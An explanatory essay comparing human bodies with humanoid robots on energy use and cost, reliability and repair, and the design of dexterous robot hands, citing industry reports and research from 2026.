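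A kilogram of body fat contains roughly 9 kilowatt-hours, enough for about 30 hours of walking, or 150 km. A kilogram of good lithium-ion cells holds about a quarter of a kilowatt-hour, which would move the robot RAIBO2 about 8 km and X2-N, on foot, 2 or 3 km.

Fat holds far more energy per kilogram than a lithium-ion cell, mainly because it burns with oxygen from the air. Burning a kilogram of fat takes nearly three kilograms of oxygen, which the body breathes in as needed instead of storing. A lithium-ion cell has to contain all the materials for its reaction, as well as metal foils and a casing, and it weighs the same empty as full. Better cells of the same type might double the energy per kilogram, but they won't multiply it by 50.

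This is the part of the human advantage that rests on physical limits, but it holds only against sealed batteries, because engines and fuel cells also use oxygen from the air. By Burden and colleagues' figures, metabolism delivers only a little more than twice as much energy per kilogram of fuel as a petrol engine. They know of no fundamental barrier to a power source that both stores more energy and delivers it faster than a body. Petrol engines are too noisy and their fumes too poisonous for use in a kitchen, but they could power robots outdoors, such as on a mountainside.

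The rest of the gap is a matter of engineering. The robots Ranger and RAIBO2 have already beaten the human cost of transport, though they can do little besides travel. Nothing in physics prevents a humanoid from doing the same, but a useful one also has to carry arms, hands and a powerful computer. The computer's energy use is the hardest part to forecast. The human brain handles perception and movement on 20 watts, but engineers don't know how to build anything like it.

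### A few hours, then a fresh battery

Most humanoids still run for much less than a working day. TechNode's *UBTECH says full-size humanoid robots typically run for only two to four* (2026) reports that UBTech's companion robot, the U1, runs for two to four hours. When critics complained, UBTech replied that this was typical for full-size humanoids across the industry.

Adding more cells has limited benefit. Hawkins (2026) explains in *Humanoid Robot Batteries* that the pack has to fit inside the torso and supply sudden bursts of power to dozens of motors as well as the computer. The legs must also hold up every extra kilogram.

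UBTech says the Walker S3, a newer robot that weighs 59 kg, can work for up to eight hours on a charge, enough for a full shift. If it used as much power per kilogram as X2-N, eight hours of continuous walking would take about 2.7 kilowatt-hours, or 11 kg of battery cells, nearly a fifth of the robot's weight. Eight hours of mostly standing would take less than 5 kg of cells. UBTech's claim is therefore easier to believe for a robot that sorts parts at a bench than for one that walks all day.

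Swapping batteries makes the difference in energy needs much less important. Boston Dynamics says its Atlas robot runs for about four hours in typical use and two when lifting heavy loads, and that it can walk to a station and change its own battery in under three minutes (Gonzales, 2026, *Boston Dynamics’ Atlas Robot Can Change Its Own Battery*). A recharge takes about 90 minutes. Since that is less than the shorter two-hour runtime, two batteries can keep one robot working around the clock, with less than 3% of its time lost to swaps.

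More robots are being designed to swap their own batteries. The Chinese company Galbot offers this feature on its S1, which runs for up to eight hours (Gonzales, 2026, *Galbot's S1 Robot Can Work for Up to 8 Hours*). Samsung may unveil a humanoid in January that would take ten minutes to swap its two packs, according to an unconfirmed report (described in Shaik, 2026, *Samsung's humanoid robot could self-swap its dual batteries*). These are mostly manufacturers' figures, and batteries lose capacity as they age. But even if real runtimes are half as long, a person, who needs meals, sleep and days off, doesn't have more endurance than a robot with a charging station nearby.

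Better cells would matter most away from such stations. In a factory, doubling the energy per kilogram would save Atlas a few three-minute stops a day or let it carry a lighter battery. For a robot that inspects pipelines, it could double how far the robot can safely go before turning back.

### What a day's energy costs

A person in a physical job needs around 3,000 kilocalories a day, or 3.5 kilowatt-hours. The robot X2-N, walking nonstop for 24 hours at 173 watts, would use 4.2 kilowatt-hours. At the same power per kilogram, a robot as heavy as a 70 kg person would draw 394 watts and use 9.5 kilowatt-hours a day.

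At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a plausible price in many countries, the heavier robot's electricity costs about $1.90 a day, plus a little for charging losses. If the worker's food costs $10 a day, food costs about 14 times as much per kilowatt-hour as electricity, so the robot could use nearly 14 times as much energy as the worker and its energy would still cost less. Halving the robot's consumption would save about a dollar a day, which is less than the wage for five minutes' work in a rich country. Energy is therefore a very small part of a robot's total hourly cost.

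People compare even worse with robots per hour of work. The worker eats 3.5 kilowatt-hours of food for each eight-hour shift, or 0.44 per working hour, because the body also uses energy at night and at weekends. The robot uses 0.39 kilowatt-hours for each hour it walks and none when switched off. The human body has a clear advantage in energy per kilometre, but employers pay for hours of work.

In rich countries, farming, processing, refrigerating and cooking food uses very roughly seven to ten units of energy for each unit eaten, so the worker's daily food may take 25 to 35 kilowatt-hours to produce. A power station that burns gas or coal also loses around half the energy in its fuel, so the robot would need about 19 kilowatt-hours of fuel a day. The robot's advantage is larger with solar power, because panels turn around a fifth of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store 1% or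 less of it as food.

Raising a worker adds about 1.5 kilowatt-hours of food energy per working day, since eighteen years of childhood take about 15,000 kilowatt-hours, spread over a 45-year career. Employers don't pay for that food directly, and people eat whether or not they have a job. Building a robot also takes energy, and the amount per working day depends on how long the robot lasts.

Far from a power supply, the weight of stored energy matters more than its price. A worker on a ten-day trip can carry all the energy they need in about 9 kg of dry food. The 70 kg robot, walking eight hours a day, would need more than 120 kg of charged battery cells for the same trip. This makes people very hard to replace in remote field work unless someone brings a generator or enough solar panels.

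## Why do bodies last decades while robots need mechanics?

A human body can do physical work for 40 years or more because it replaces worn material while it works. Robots can't do this, so a worn gear stays worn until someone changes it. People also miss work through illness, and a mechanic can replace a robot's arm the same day, so the difference is easy to overstate. Robots' main disadvantage is that they need human mechanics to stay in service.

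### How tissue repairs itself

When a knife cuts a finger, platelets, which are cell fragments in the blood, stick to the torn vessel within seconds. Threads of a protein called fibrin then bind them into a clot, and a small cut usually stops bleeding within minutes. Over the next few days, white blood cells clear away bacteria and dead tissue. Skin cells spread in from the edges, while cells underneath fill the gap with collagen, the fibre that gives skin its strength. The scar has only about a fifth of the skin's original strength after three weeks and levels off at around 80% after a few months.

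Bone heals better than skin. Blood clots around the break, cartilage bridges it within two or three weeks, and new bone replaces the cartilage over the next couple of months. The body then reshapes the repair for months or years, and the bone can end up as strong as before.

Much of the body's maintenance happens before anything breaks. Cells remove and rebuild roughly a tenth of an adult's skeleton every year, and the outer layer of skin renews itself about once a month. Muscle also adapts to load, unlike a gearbox, which only wears. Hard lifting strains muscle fibres, and the body repairs them and adds protein, so within limits a worker who lifts regularly gets stronger.

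### Where healing stops

The cartilage in joints has no blood vessels and few cells, so it barely heals. More than 500 million people live with osteoarthritis. Adults can't regrow a finger beyond its tip. A cut nerve in the arm may grow back at about a millimetre a day, but a severed spinal cord does not reconnect. Muscle declines from middle age and healing slows, which is one reason people often leave heavy jobs before pension age.

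The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.6 million work injuries and illnesses at private employers in 2023, or 2.4 for every 100 full-time workers. That is about one for every 83,000 hours worked. Workers lose far more time to ordinary sickness. Britain's Office for National Statistics estimated that workers lost 2% of their hours to sickness and injury in 2024, or 4.4 days each. Bodies also need maintenance. Americans spent about $14,600 per person on health care in 2023, though much of it was for people past working age.

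Some of those repairs use engineered parts. More than half of artificial hips last 25 years, which at about a million steps per leg per year means 25 million movements without maintenance. Metal and plastic can last through much of a career in physical work. But a humanoid has dozens of joints that need motors, gears and wiring, which an artificial hip doesn't have.

### Forty actuators, one breakdown

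Engineers measure reliability by mean time between failures (MTBF), the average working time before a machine breaks down. Availability is the share of time in which the machine can work:

availability = MTBF / (MTBF + repair time)

Suppose a humanoid has 40 actuators, each of which fails on average once in 20,000 hours, or more than two years of nonstop running. If the failures are independent and any one stops the robot, the failure rates add up, so the robot fails 40 times in 20,000 hours, or about once every 500. That is about three weeks of round-the-clock work, or three months of eight-hour weekday shifts.

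How much this matters depends on the repair. For a robot that would otherwise run day and night:

| Repair | Time out of service | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic and spare part on site | 4 hours | 99% |
| Technician has to travel | 2 days | 91% |
| Robot goes back to the factory | 2 weeks | 60% |

The same formula works for people. If a typical sickness absence lasts three working days, the British figures imply that a worker is off sick about once every 1,150 working hours and is available 98% of the time. The robot in the example breaks down more than twice as often, yet it is available slightly more of the time. It needs a mechanic on site to achieve this, while the worker usually recovers by staying at home.

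Improving the parts is slow. For the robot to run 5,000 hours between failures, each actuator would have to average 200,000 hours, or 23 years of continuous running. Designers can also let the robot keep working with a fault, as a person does with a sore finger. If 16 of the 40 actuators were in the fingers and the robot could work without any one of them, it would stop only about every 830 hours, even without better actuators. In *Ramping Figure 03 Production*, the American company Figure AI describes software "fallback ladders" that let its Figure 03 humanoid continue with reduced performance after a non-critical fault.

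The example leaves out computers, cables and sensors, which also fail, and it assumes a constant failure rate. Machines tend to fail most when they are new, because of bad parts or assembly, and again when they are old. To catch the early failures, Figure AI puts new robots through thousands of squats, shoulder presses and other exercises. Just over 80% of its robots pass the final factory tests the first time, and the rest need more work before they enter service.

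### What humanoids have managed in service

Figure AI's published accounts give running hours but no failure rate. *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports that the company's earlier model, the Figure 02, loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a car plant in South Carolina, running for just over 1,250 hours across 11 months. A robot like the one in the example would have broken down two or three times in those hours. The company mentions "minimal hardware failures" but doesn't give a number. It had also set a target of zero human interventions per shift, but Assembly Magazine points out that it shared no data on whether the robots met its targets.

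The company has since had three Figure 03 robots take turns sorting packages for 200 hours in front of a live camera, according to heise's *Figure AI demonstrates robot in 200-hour work deployment*. They handled 249,560 packages, dropping or misplacing some. The company's chief executive, Brett Adcock, reported no hardware failures.

Two hundred hours, with only one robot sorting at a time, is too short to show much about reliability. A robot that fails every 500 hours on average would have about a two-in-three chance of running that long without a breakdown, and one that fails every 67 hours on average would still have a 5% chance. To show with 95% confidence that a robot averages at least 500 hours between failures, a company would need about 1,500 hours without a failure.

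In October 2026 Figure AI walked one robot on a treadmill for nine days, aiming to run it until it broke. The robot, powered through a cable, took 1.2 million steps, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas lors d'un test d'endurance* (2026). That is 600,000 steps per leg, a small fraction of what an artificial hip withstands.

The largest total comes from Agility Robotics, whose Digit humanoids have logged more than 65,000 operating hours at nine customer sites, according to *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC* (Crowe, 2026). At one failure every 500 hours, that fleet would have broken down about 130 times, so Agility should know its real failure rate fairly well. Crowe reports no such figure from the company's filing, but more may come out now that Agility is listed. In *These humanoid robots will bring clarity to all the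 hype*, Black (2026) expects quarterly updates to include mechanical problems.

The prices in the filing give an indirect clue. Agility assumes that its next Digit will last five years. A customer who buys one for $200,000 will pay roughly $36,000 a year for software and maintenance, or $18 an hour if the robot works 2,000 hours a year and $6 if it works 6,000. Either rate is far higher than the hourly cost of the robot's electricity.

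Five years is short compared with a human career but ambitious for a machine with this many moving parts. A car that lasts 240,000 km at an average of 48 km/h runs for 5,000 hours. To last five years at 6,000 hours a year, a Digit would have to run for 30,000 hours, six times as long as the car.

Robots also need help when nothing has broken. The G2, an industrial robot from the Chinese company AgiBot, loads tablets into test stations with a success rate above 99.9%, according to IIoT World. At the reported 310 tablets an hour, a success rate of exactly 99.9% would mean a failed attempt about every three hours. If each failure needed a person, the factory would have to keep someone nearby. In a one-shift trial at an electronics manufacturer, the G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error, according to its maker's figures in Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test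 on the factory floor* (2026). The maker did not say how many other shifts went less well.

### The mechanics

Humanoids sold in 2025 began to come out of warranty in the second half of 2026, and repairing them has become a trade in China. 快科技 reported in December on a 20-year-old in Hangzhou who repaired lifts until he saw a video about robot repair. After about a month of training, he could diagnose some faults in robot dogs by himself. Humanoids are harder to repair because the mechanic has to understand the software as well as the hardware. He says their most common faults are burnt-out motors, broken joints and worn wiring.

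One skilled mechanic estimates that he repairs about 30 robots a month. At that rate, if humanoids ran day and night and failed every 500 hours, one mechanic could look after about 20 of them, or about 90 if they worked single shifts. A million humanoids working around the clock would need nearly 50,000 mechanics to keep running.

### Hands wear out first

The forearm, which drives the wrist, failed more often than any other part of the Figure 02 at BMW. It has to fit three degrees of freedom, electronics and cables into a narrow space where heat builds up. For the next model, Figure AI removed a circuit board and the cables that flexed with the wrist.

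Robot hands can fail much sooner. In Yicai's *人形机器人的寿命短板* (2026), a manager at a Chinese robot company said some hands the company bought broke after about 50 lifts of roughly 5 kg. The supplier, Inspire Robots, called the case unrepresentative and said its hands had lasted up to a million cycles in tests under load. The manager was fairly forgiving because the pair cost less than 10,000 yuan (about $1,400).

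Dong Qinpeng, who leads robot development at the warehouse automation company Geek+, told Yicai that a robot picking goods in a warehouse makes 8,000 to 10,000 grasps a day. Hands from the leading suppliers last 300,000 to 500,000 grasps, he said, so they wear out after one or two months. Those hands have few degrees of freedom, and hands with more joints have more parts that can break.

The 200-hour sorting test is also limited evidence of durability, because each Figure 03 handled about 83,000 packages on average, far fewer than even the shorter-lived hands in Dong's estimate can handle.

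Human hands can keep up a similar pace. In an earlier ten-hour contest, heise reports, an intern sorted 12,924 packages and a Figure 03 robot sorted 12,732, but the intern was under much greater physical strain. A night's rest repairs much of that strain, but someone who did this work every day for months could well develop an injury that rest doesn't cure.

Companies can make robot hands last longer by giving up some dexterity. Two-fingered grippers have few problems with wear, according to Dong, but they can't pick up everything in a warehouse that stocks a million different products. Geek+ chose three fingers, partly to leave room for sturdier motors and better cable routes. Adding a sense of touch makes this tradeoff harder. Newman (2026) notes in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard* that some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a fingertip, but none has made them tough enough for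 heavy use. Human fingertips withstand heavy use partly by growing new skin.

The American company Reflex Robotics wants its robots' joints to last 20 million flexes, according to Life.ru's *Дорогие и недостаточно надёжные* (2026), which summarises an article in The Economist. At one flex per grasp, a hand that met this target would last about five and a half years in a warehouse, at least 40 times as long as the hands Dong describes.

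In the meantime, replacing the hands regularly may be cheap enough. If a $1,400 pair lasted a month, replacements would cost about $17,000 a year. That would be tolerable for a robot that did the work of two or three warehouse workers in a rich country, but not for one that replaced a single worker in a poor country.

### Materials that close their own cuts

Some robot materials can already heal. *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient* (Dam, 2026) gives examples such as tendon modules that contain liquid metal and grippers that respond to heat.

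Many self-healing rubbers rely on chemical bonds that can break and re-form. Researchers at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel built soft grippers from a rubber whose bonds break at around 80°C and re-form as it cools. A cut gripper regained nearly all its performance after being heated and cooled. A later version healed at room temperature but took about a week to recover roughly 90% of its strength. Cornell University engineers built a soft four-legged robot that could detect a puncture in its leg and seal it in about a minute without heat.

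Metal parts usually need a heater to repair themselves. Engineers at the University of Tokyo gave a robot's leg tendon a link designed to snap in a hard landing. The link contained an alloy with a low melting point, so the robot could melt it and rejoin the broken ends in about half an hour.

These methods rejoin material that is still there, whereas the body also brings in new material through the blood. A University of Illinois team came closer to copying that by running two liquids through channels in a sheet of plastic. When they punched a hole more than 3 cm wide, the liquids filled it within 20 minutes and hardened. Three hours later, the patch absorbed about 62% as much impact energy as undamaged plastic.

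None of this helps much with the faults the Hangzhou mechanic sees most. Self-healing insulation might protect some worn cables, but it can't rewind a burnt-out motor or replace metal worn off a gear. Part of the difficulty is that a material heals by itself when its molecules can move around, which tends to make it soft, and gear teeth have to be hard. Self-healing materials therefore look most promising for skins, soft grippers and seals, and much less promising for the actuators inside.

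### Robots that take parts from other robots

In *Robot Metabolism*, Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues at Columbia University (2024) tried replacing whole parts instead of healing them. They built robots from identical bars that can attach to one another and let go. Each bar weighs 280 grams, carries its own batteries and motors, and can stretch from 28 to 43 cm. Magnets at both ends turn freely, so bars can join at almost any angle. Six bars make a pyramid that moves by toppling over, and adding a seventh as a walking stick makes it about two-thirds faster on a gentle slope.

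In the repair experiment, the walking stick stood in for a bar with a flat battery. The pyramid first latched onto a fresh bar nearby. The old bar then contracted and pulled in its magnets, so it dropped off and rolled away downhill. The pyramid toppled twice to get into position, picked up the new bar, swung it inside and walked on. The exchange took a little over six minutes.

The team set strict rules for what counts as robot metabolism. A robot may take in only energy and parts, and only robots made of the same components may help it. The experiments followed these rules physically, but a person steered the bars from a keyboard. Forming the first pyramid took dozens of attempts while the team adjusted the surroundings and the operator practised. In a separate experiment, one robot lifted loose bars to help them form another pyramid, and three of the last ten attempts succeeded.

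The name also overstates what the robots do. An animal breaks food down into small molecules and builds its own tissue from them. These robots can only pick up finished bars, each containing more than $200 of materials, so a factory still does the equivalent of growing the tissue. Wyder and colleagues hope to make much smaller modules and build robots from millions of them, much as life builds countless proteins from about 20 amino acids. For now, the simple design of identical bars lets a robot repair itself but also prevents it from doing any useful work.

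### Robots as each other's mechanics

Robots may not need to heal if they can repair each other. A spare could take over a broken robot's work while a third robot replaces the faulty part in a workshop. The spare would run the same software, so it would start with all the skills of the robot it replaced, whereas a new human worker might need years of training.

Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluator METR, and the journalist Timothy B. Lee give different weight to robots' hardware in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*. Lee doubts that a robot could be economical if its elbow motor wore out every week and it had to go back to the factory, whereas a body can work for 10, 20 or 30 years. He accepts that if AI systems needed only a thousand humanoid bodies, they could manage with ones that broke weekly by constantly repairing or replacing them, but he thinks they would need tens of millions. Cotra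 thinks robots are not very useful today mainly because of what they can't yet understand and decide.

Companies have shown parts of such a system. Figure AI says its diagnostic software can find the root cause of a fault within minutes, and that another program tracks each robot's health and coordinates the fleet. Figure's package-sorting robots took over from one another when their batteries ran low, and Atlas can change its own battery. Factory arms have swapped their own tools for decades, using quick-release couplings at the wrist. A hand attached this way could be one of the first worn parts that humanoids learn to replace themselves.

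Changing an actuator inside an arm is much harder. A mechanic has to open a tight housing, unplug small connectors, route cables so that they won't rub, and test how the robot moves. None of these companies reports a robot doing this to another robot, and the service system that Figure AI describes still sends robots to be repaired with purpose-built tooling. The main obstacle for an AI system is probably handling small, awkward parts rather than learning the job, since a lift repairer learned the basics in about a month. Manufacturers could make the handling easier by building robots from sealed modules that come out with a few bolts and one plug.

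The repair labour would be modest. A robot that ran day and night and failed every 500 hours would need about 18 repairs a year. At four hours each, these would take about 70 hours of another robot's time, so one robot in every hundred or so could keep the rest running. If robots took five times as long as human mechanics, about one in 25 would have to do repairs.

However, the fleet would need many spare parts. Each repair in the example uses one new actuator, so a robot would go through nearly half its 40 actuators every year. At that rate, 350 robots would need over 6,000 replacements a year. Figure AI had made just over 9,000 actuators in total by the time it had delivered about 350 robots. A fleet that repaired itself would still depend on factories for motors, gearboxes and circuit boards.

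Old robots could supply some of these parts, but taking them apart is expensive. When Figure AI retired its Figure 02 fleet in September 2026, it had the robots jump into molten steel at a Finnish foundry. The company explains in *F.02 Decommission* (2026) that it wanted to protect its designs, and that dismantling each robot would have taken its technical staff long enough to delay the next model. The robots' parts were evidently worth less to the company than its engineers' time. Salvage would make more sense if robots could do the dismantling cheaply.

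No law of physics keeps robots from lasting longer. Makers of factory arms commonly advertise tens of thousands of hours between failures, although those arms have only about six joints and can be as heavy as necessary. Humanoid makers began collecting failure data from large fleets only in 2025 and 2026, and common faults should become rarer as the makers redesign the parts that break. Hands that last a year instead of a month seem achievable within a few years. The date when robots will be able to repair one another is harder to predict, because repair takes the manual skill they also lack in other work.

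## What can a human hand do that a robot hand cannot?

To replace a robot's elbow motor, a mechanic has to find a small connector by feel and unplug it without breaking it. The best robot hands now have about as many joints as a human hand, and some press almost as hard. They mainly lack skin that is as sensitive as a human's, covers the whole hand and lasts for years. Roboticists disagree about how much this matters, because people can do a great deal with poor hands, while robots still do badly with good ones.

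*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) calls a hand dexterous if it can change an object's position or angle without putting it down. A two-fingered gripper can hold almost anything, but it usually has to put a screwdriver down and pick it up again to turn it around.

### Muscles, tendons and skin

Khamis counts 29 muscles in the hand and forearm, which give the hand 27 degrees of freedom (*Evolving humanoid robotic dexterity from toddler to adult*, 2023). About 20 to 22 of those degrees of freedom matter in practice, according to Gasgoo's *Dextrous Hands* (2026).

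The strongest muscles that bend the fingers are in the forearm. They pull on tendons that run through the wrist, which is why the forearm tightens when someone makes a fist. Smaller muscles in the palm spread the fingers and swing the thumb across to meet them. Because the muscles are outside the fingers, the fingers can be thin and light without being weak.

Soft skin improves a hand's grip even without the sense of touch. A soft fingertip flattens against a glass, forming a contact patch that resists twisting, whereas a hard one touches the glass at little more than a point.

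The gripping side of one hand also contains about 17,000 touch receptors, packed most densely at the fingertips, where there are around 240 per square centimetre. *Foundations of Touch* matches the four main types with robot sensors:

| Receptor | What it responds to | Similar robot sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Merkel disc | Steady pressure and shape | Pad whose electrical resistance changes under pressure |
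| Meissner corpuscle | Light touch and slipping | Pad whose stored charge changes under pressure |
| Ruffini ending | Stretching of the skin | Strain gauge |
| Pacinian corpuscle | Vibration, from 40 to 400 cycles per second | Crystal that produces a voltage when it vibrates |

Other sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and tension, so people know where their fingers are with their eyes shut.

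### When a glass starts to slip

Consider someone holding a 300-gram glass of water between thumb and finger. It weighs about 3 newtons, and friction at the two contacts has to carry all of that:

minimum squeeze = weight / (2 × friction coefficient)

With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a person must squeeze the glass with at least 3 newtons to hold it. The brain guesses the force from how the glass looks and from past experience, then adds a small margin, so the person might squeeze with 4 newtons.

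If condensation then lowers the coefficient of friction to 0.3, the minimum grip force rises to 5 newtons and the glass begins to slide. The edges of the contact patch slip first, which sets off the Meissner and Pacinian receptors. Their signals travel up the arm, and the hand tightens about 70 milliseconds later, before the person decides to act. Once the glass is still, the Merkel discs register the new steady pressure, and the brain uses a firmer grip for the next wet glass.

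Friction still supports 2.4 newtons of the glass's 3-newton weight during the slip, so the glass accelerates at only about 2 metres per second squared. It slides half a centimetre before the grip tightens. A person relying on sight would need around 200 milliseconds to react, and by then the glass would have slid 4 centimetres.

A robot doesn't have to be slower than this, because electrical signals travel much faster through wires than through nerves. *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (Pei, 2026) describes recent systems in which a slower program chooses the movements and a fast controller beneath it handles contact. But the controller can only respond to a slip that a sensor has detected.

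### Robot hands in 2026

Robot hands have improved quickly in the past two years, and prices have fallen even faster. The Shadow Hand, long a standard research model, costs more than $100,000. Pei reports that the Dex5-S, a hand with 22 degrees of freedom, now sells for about $6,500, and that a simpler hand with six sells for under $1,000.

| Hand | Independently driven degrees of freedom | Where the motors are | Other reported figures |
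|---|---|---|---|
| Human | About 20 to 22 | Muscles mostly in the forearm | About 400 g without the forearm; pinches with 50 to 80 N |
| Shadow Hand | 20 | Forearm | 4.3 kg; about 10 N at the fingertip |
| 1X NEO | 22, plus 3 at the wrist | Forearm | Up to 45 N at the end of the finger |
| Sharpa Wave | 22 | Hand | More than 1,000 touch sensors per fingertip |
| Linker Hand O30 | 20 | Hand | 740 g; rated to carry 30 kg |
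| DexLink | 16 | Hand | 320 g; costs less than $400 to build |

The Shadow Hand's weight and force figures come from *SyLink Hand* (2026), and most of the other robot figures come from the makers, who don't all measure the same thing. Some count every joint as a degree of freedom, even when several joints share a motor. Peak force also depends on the finger's posture. 1X's *NEO's Hands* (2026) gives a peak torque of 2.6 newton-metres at the knuckle. That would produce only about 29 newtons at the tip of a straight 9 cm finger, so the 45 newtons presumably apply to a bent finger.

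Some robot hands now have more joints than human hands. In July 2026 a Chinese company released a hand with 42 independent degrees of freedom, about twice as many as a person's, and fingers that can rotate through a full circle. The extra joints may not help much, though. The electronics company Xiaomi studied 1,827 factory procedures and found that hands with 17 to 21 degrees of freedom grasped objects stably 15% to 38% more often than hands with 6 to 15. The gains shrank beyond 23. Xiaomi has an interest in this finding because it makes a hand with 21 degrees of freedom, but Pei notes that independent designs also support it.

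Robot hands vary widely in speed. Honda's 16-joint hand moves its joints at up to 180 degrees per second, so a finger needs half a second to bend 90 degrees. A person can do this in less than half that time. The German Awiwi hand reached about 3,500 degrees per second by storing energy in springs and releasing it suddenly, much as people do when they snap their fingers. The springs also let it survive a hammer blow.

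### Motors in the hand or in the forearm

The simplest design puts a motor at each joint. The relation between the motor's movement and the joint's is then known exactly, which makes the hand easier to simulate and train. Inspire Robots used this design in a new hand with 22 degrees of freedom, according to Gasgoo's *Inspire Robots Debuts 22-DOF Fully Direct-Drive Dexterous Hand at IROS 2026* (2026).

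Motors small enough to fit inside a finger are weak, because a motor's strength falls faster than its size. A motor half as long and half as wide has an eighth of the volume and can sustain only about a tenth of the turning force before it overheats. A finger-sized motor, about 10 mm across, typically produces a few thousandths of a newton-metre. It would need a gear ratio of several hundred to one to hold 1 newton-metre at the knuckle.

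High gearing makes a robot finger strong but insensitive to light contact. According to 1X, many robot hands use gear ratios of 100:1 or 200:1, and at those ratios friction in the gears absorbs the small forces of contact before they reach the motor.

Putting the motors in the forearm makes room for bigger ones. 1X uses gear ratios of only 5:1 to 15:1, so a push on the fingertip travels back along the tendon to the motor, and the joints themselves can measure force.

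Tendons stretch, go slack and rub against their guides. A cable that bends through a right angle over a surface with a friction coefficient of 0.1 loses about 15% of its pull, and the loss changes as the wrist moves. Tendons also don't eliminate the weight of the drive system. *DexLink Hand* (2026) describes a cheap hand with 22 degrees of freedom that needs a 750-gram drive unit in the forearm. Software can compensate for some of these problems. In one experiment that Pei describes, a trained network predicted the forces in the tendons to within 3% of the motors' maximum, and fingertip tracking improved by half.

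Many robot hands launched in 2026 combine the two designs, using tendons for strong gripping and small motors in the palm for spreading the fingers and moving the thumb. Human hands are arranged in much the same way.

Even with ample funding, Tesla has found robot hands hard to manufacture. It moved all the hand actuators of its Optimus humanoid into the forearm (The Decoder, *Tesla gives Optimus robot a new hand with improved grip and sensors*). In September 2026, The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* reported that Tesla had raised production about tenfold but still had trouble with the hands. The company is aiming for 20,000 robots a week (Tangermann, 2026, *Tesla Reportedly Can't Get the Hands to Work on Its Optimus Robot*). That would take 40,000 hands a week, whereas China sold about 19,200 dexterous hands in all of 2025 (People's Daily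 Online, 2026, *Getting a grip*). In October, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, put the first customer deliveries at late 2027, citing hands, durability and AI (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*).

### Brooks's argument about touch

Rodney Brooks's *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argued in September 2025 that humanoid companies were training their robots on the wrong data. If he is right, better motors and tendons won't be enough for a robot hand to match a human one.

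He begins with the successes that inspired them: speech recognition, image labelling and language models. All three improved enormously once engineers let networks learn from huge amounts of data, but none of them started from raw signals. Speech software cuts sound into slices of about 25 milliseconds and splits them into frequency bands, using methods from telephone engineering. Image networks have a structure modelled on the visual cortex. Language models work on text that other software has divided into word fragments.

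Nobody can record what a fingertip feels, store it and play it back to another person, although people have long known how to record sounds, pictures and words so that others can make sense of them later.

Brooks then argues that human dexterity depends on touch. He cites two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long. She can still see, and can still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles.

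Figure AI and Tesla said they would train their robots on video of people doing chores. Video shows where the fingers go but not how hard they press, so Brooks concludes that no amount of video will produce dexterity. He also suspects that the robots are learning the wrong kind of thing. Most learn a policy that turns the current sensor readings directly into the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it.

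The claim about touch is better supported than the claim about what machines can learn without it. Brooks admits that language models succeeded without the physical experience that he and nearly everyone else had expected them to need. The woman in the experiment had relied on her fingertips all her life and had just lost the feeling in them, yet she still lit the match. As one reader of Brooks's essay pointed out, a robot that never had touch might learn other ways to do the job. Brooks replied that he did not object to other sensors, only to the idea that ordinary cameras would be enough.

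Another reader mentioned a woman born without a sense of touch who lives independently and works as a law clerk. Brooks answered that her dexterity is very different from other people's and far from what factory work or nursing requires. His answer seems fair, though he is also conceding that a person can do a good deal without touch. Brooks also has a commercial interest, since his company sells wheeled warehouse robots to customers that humanoid makers want too.

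### Substitutes for skin

Some humanoid makers have since moved towards Brooks's view. Figure AI announced a fingertip sensor in October 2025 that can detect a force of three grams, and 1X now calls vision alone "insufficient for many tasks". The Sharpa Wave can detect 0.005 newtons, or about half a gram, according to Asian Robotics Review's *Impatient for Results?*. A healthy human fingertip can feel a nylon thread pressing with about 0.07 grams. People are therefore still more sensitive, but few jobs depend on the difference.

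Robot skin has more trouble with size, coverage and wear. Figure AI developed its own sensor because it found the ones on the market could not withstand real use. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, told 80,000 Hours about a popular alternative, in which a camera inside the fingertip watches a soft gel from behind. When the gel presses on a coin, the camera can see the outline of the head on it. But the device tends to be larger than a human thumb, and its surface wears down.

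Some tasks need little touch sensing. One robot hand described by Abuelsamen rotates objects without cameras, using 16 sensors that register only whether something is touching them. Other hands estimate an object's stiffness from the pull on their tendons. Figure AI also puts a camera in each palm, which helps because the hand often blocks the head cameras' view of the object it is holding.

Khamis argues that good touch sensing makes even a two-fingered gripper precise. A gripper that can measure force, friction and slip can apply just enough pressure to hold an object of unknown weight. She co-founded a company that sells such sensors, but the physics is the same as for the wet glass. Even with such sensing, the gripper still can't turn the glass around in its grasp.

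Brooks's point about recording has held up better than his point about the companies. Researchers now record touch with sensor gloves and a device from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that fixes a touch-sensitive robot hand about 10 cm from the wearer's own. But different sensors produce different signals, and Pei finds only limited evidence that a skill learned with one works with another. A touch recording may therefore be of little use to anyone whose robot has different touch sensors, whereas a photograph from almost any camera can help train an image model.

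### Is the hand or the mind holding robots back?

Ajeya Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by what they can't understand and decide, and what people do with crude hands gives her view some support. Many people who have lost a hand learn to dress and cook with a split hook, which only opens and closes. Surgeons sew up wounds with the small pincers of a da Vinci robot, though most versions give them no sense of touch. People do good work with both of these tools, which are much simpler than the Sharpa Wave.

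Abuelsamen reviewed 113 methods for training dexterous hands and found that almost all the experiments used one of the same four hands. None used any of eight other hands that anyone can buy or build. This also suggests that hardware is not the only obstacle, because researchers would presumably have tried the alternatives sooner if it were.

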